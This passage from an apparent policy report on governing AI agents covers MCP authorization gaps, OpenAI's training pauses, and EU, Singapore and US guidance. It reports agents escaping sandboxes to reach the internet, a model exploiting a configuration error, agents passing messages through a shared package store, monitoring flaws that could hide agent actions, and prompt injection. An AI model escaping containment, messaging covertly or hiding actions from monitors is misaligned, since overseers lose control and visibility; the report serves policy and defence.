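A valid login doesn't mean that a particular action is allowed. According to Suresh and Gao, MCP's authorization rules do not standardise checks on the purpose of a call, the source of its arguments, the steps that must come first, or combinations of permissions that no agent should hold. An MCP payment server can confirm that the refund agent is allowed to use it, but the shop has to add its own check that this customer is owed $20.74.

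The protocol also lets a server request more information from the user during a task. This helps when an order number is missing, but a request for a password would look much the same. NIST notes a warning in the protocol against using the feature for sensitive information. The deployer still has to block such requests, since a malicious server can send them despite the warning.

NIST has treated much of this area as unsettled. In February 2026, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked companies how they identify agents, what support they see for MCP, and how existing access standards would have to change.

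### Restrictions that developers imposed

Companies that build models can limit access before a deployer is involved. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The restriction controls who can use these abilities but doesn't remove them from the model. Such restrictions can also inconvenience defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse an attack.

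In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. The company said the work came at "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, according to Profile's Russian news report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

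OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted all use of them with tools. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

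OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup, some of which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

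OpenAI itself decided to resume training, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it announced the decision on 23 October, about three weeks later. The training now runs without internet access. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

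### Binding law and voluntary guidance

Few official rules deal directly with an agent's tools or memory, and most of those that do are voluntary.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding in the EU | Personal data, including data in an agent's memory |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Binding in the EU | A model's tools as one sign of systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | How developers can meet the Act's duties for such models |
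| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Limits, human accountability and technical controls |
| US key practices for incidents | Voluntary | Access, networks and monitoring in training and testing |
| NIST's identity tenets | Voluntary | Agents' identities, permissions and records |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks serious and widespread enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, number of users, and capabilities, such as its autonomy and the tools it can access.

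Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the annex, a model's access to tools helps decide whether its developer has these duties, but the annex doesn't prohibit any tool or require a permission check. This criterion is awkward to apply because deployers can connect a model to new tools after its release. The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by treating access to tools as a possible source of risk and calling for developers to test a model with tools and scaffolds like those it is expected to have in use.

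Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and updated in May, is for organisations that build or deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

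The standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published the most specific US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), after the summer's incidents. It recommends giving agents only the access they need and letting them connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It also advises discarding infrastructure after a single use where possible, which would have removed the shared package store that OpenAI's agents used to leave each other messages. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

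The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. Its central definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed, including unauthorised payments, but leaves out some failures that matter to a shop. For example, if an attacker's hidden message causes an agent to make a payment, the agencies count the payment as instructed, so the definition excludes prompt injection.

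NIST followed with ten principles for agents' identities on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are high, and records that an agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten and plans a practical guide with worked examples.

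Voluntary guidance can still affect companies. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on agents may influence what buyers demand of suppliers and what regulators expect of the companies they oversee.

The Princeton group behind the reliability study asked NIST to consider agents' consistency as well as their access. Its *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that inconsistency is a security problem even when there is no attacker. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts may have exactly the right permissions and still apply the rules unevenly.

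The group recommends setting minimum reliability scores that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox. These should be higher for an agent that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Deployers should repeat the tests regularly, because a model update can make an agent less consistent. They should also be able to undo an agent's actions, especially where nobody reviews its work before it takes effect. NIST's ten principles cover identity, access and records, but not how often an agent makes the right decision.

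### Should rules apply to the model, the scaffold or the deployment?

The case for regulating models is that a few companies build the most capable ones, and a dangerous ability can spread to every product that uses them. Developers can test for that ability before release, which a small company using the model could not do. Rules for deployers also come too late for incidents that happen before deployment, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

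One argument against strict rules for models is that a model's weights alone don't determine what an agent can reach or how well it performs. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its scaffold, so a test of the model also measures the scaffold, which users can change. Strict rules would also burden harmless uses, such as an agent that can only read documents.

Supporters of rules for scaffolds can cite the most direct measurements. AgentCap cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33 percent to zero on one set of tasks without changing the model. A regulator could require a permission check before every payment and inspect the program that performs it. But anyone can write a scaffold, and developers change them constantly. A legal definition would also be hard to draft because engineers disagree about what counts as a scaffold.

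Rules for deployments put the duty on whoever decides what an agent is for and how much it can spend. The same model and scaffold may be acceptable for suggesting refunds but not for paying them without review. The law already works partly this way. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. However, a deployer may not be able to see or fix a fault inside the model, and compensation doesn't restore a deleted database.

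Some critics think current guidance focuses on the wrong party. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave the organisations that agents attack dangerously exposed. Hugging Face, for example, had no control over OpenAI's model, scaffold or test, and could protect itself only by securing its own systems.

The incidents suggest that whoever can change a limit should be responsible for it. Only OpenAI could have separated the agents that shared its package store, and only the shop can decide to cap its agent's refunds at $50. This rule is harder to apply when one company supplies the model, another the scaffold and a third the payment tool, because each can reasonably claim that the missing check was another company's job.
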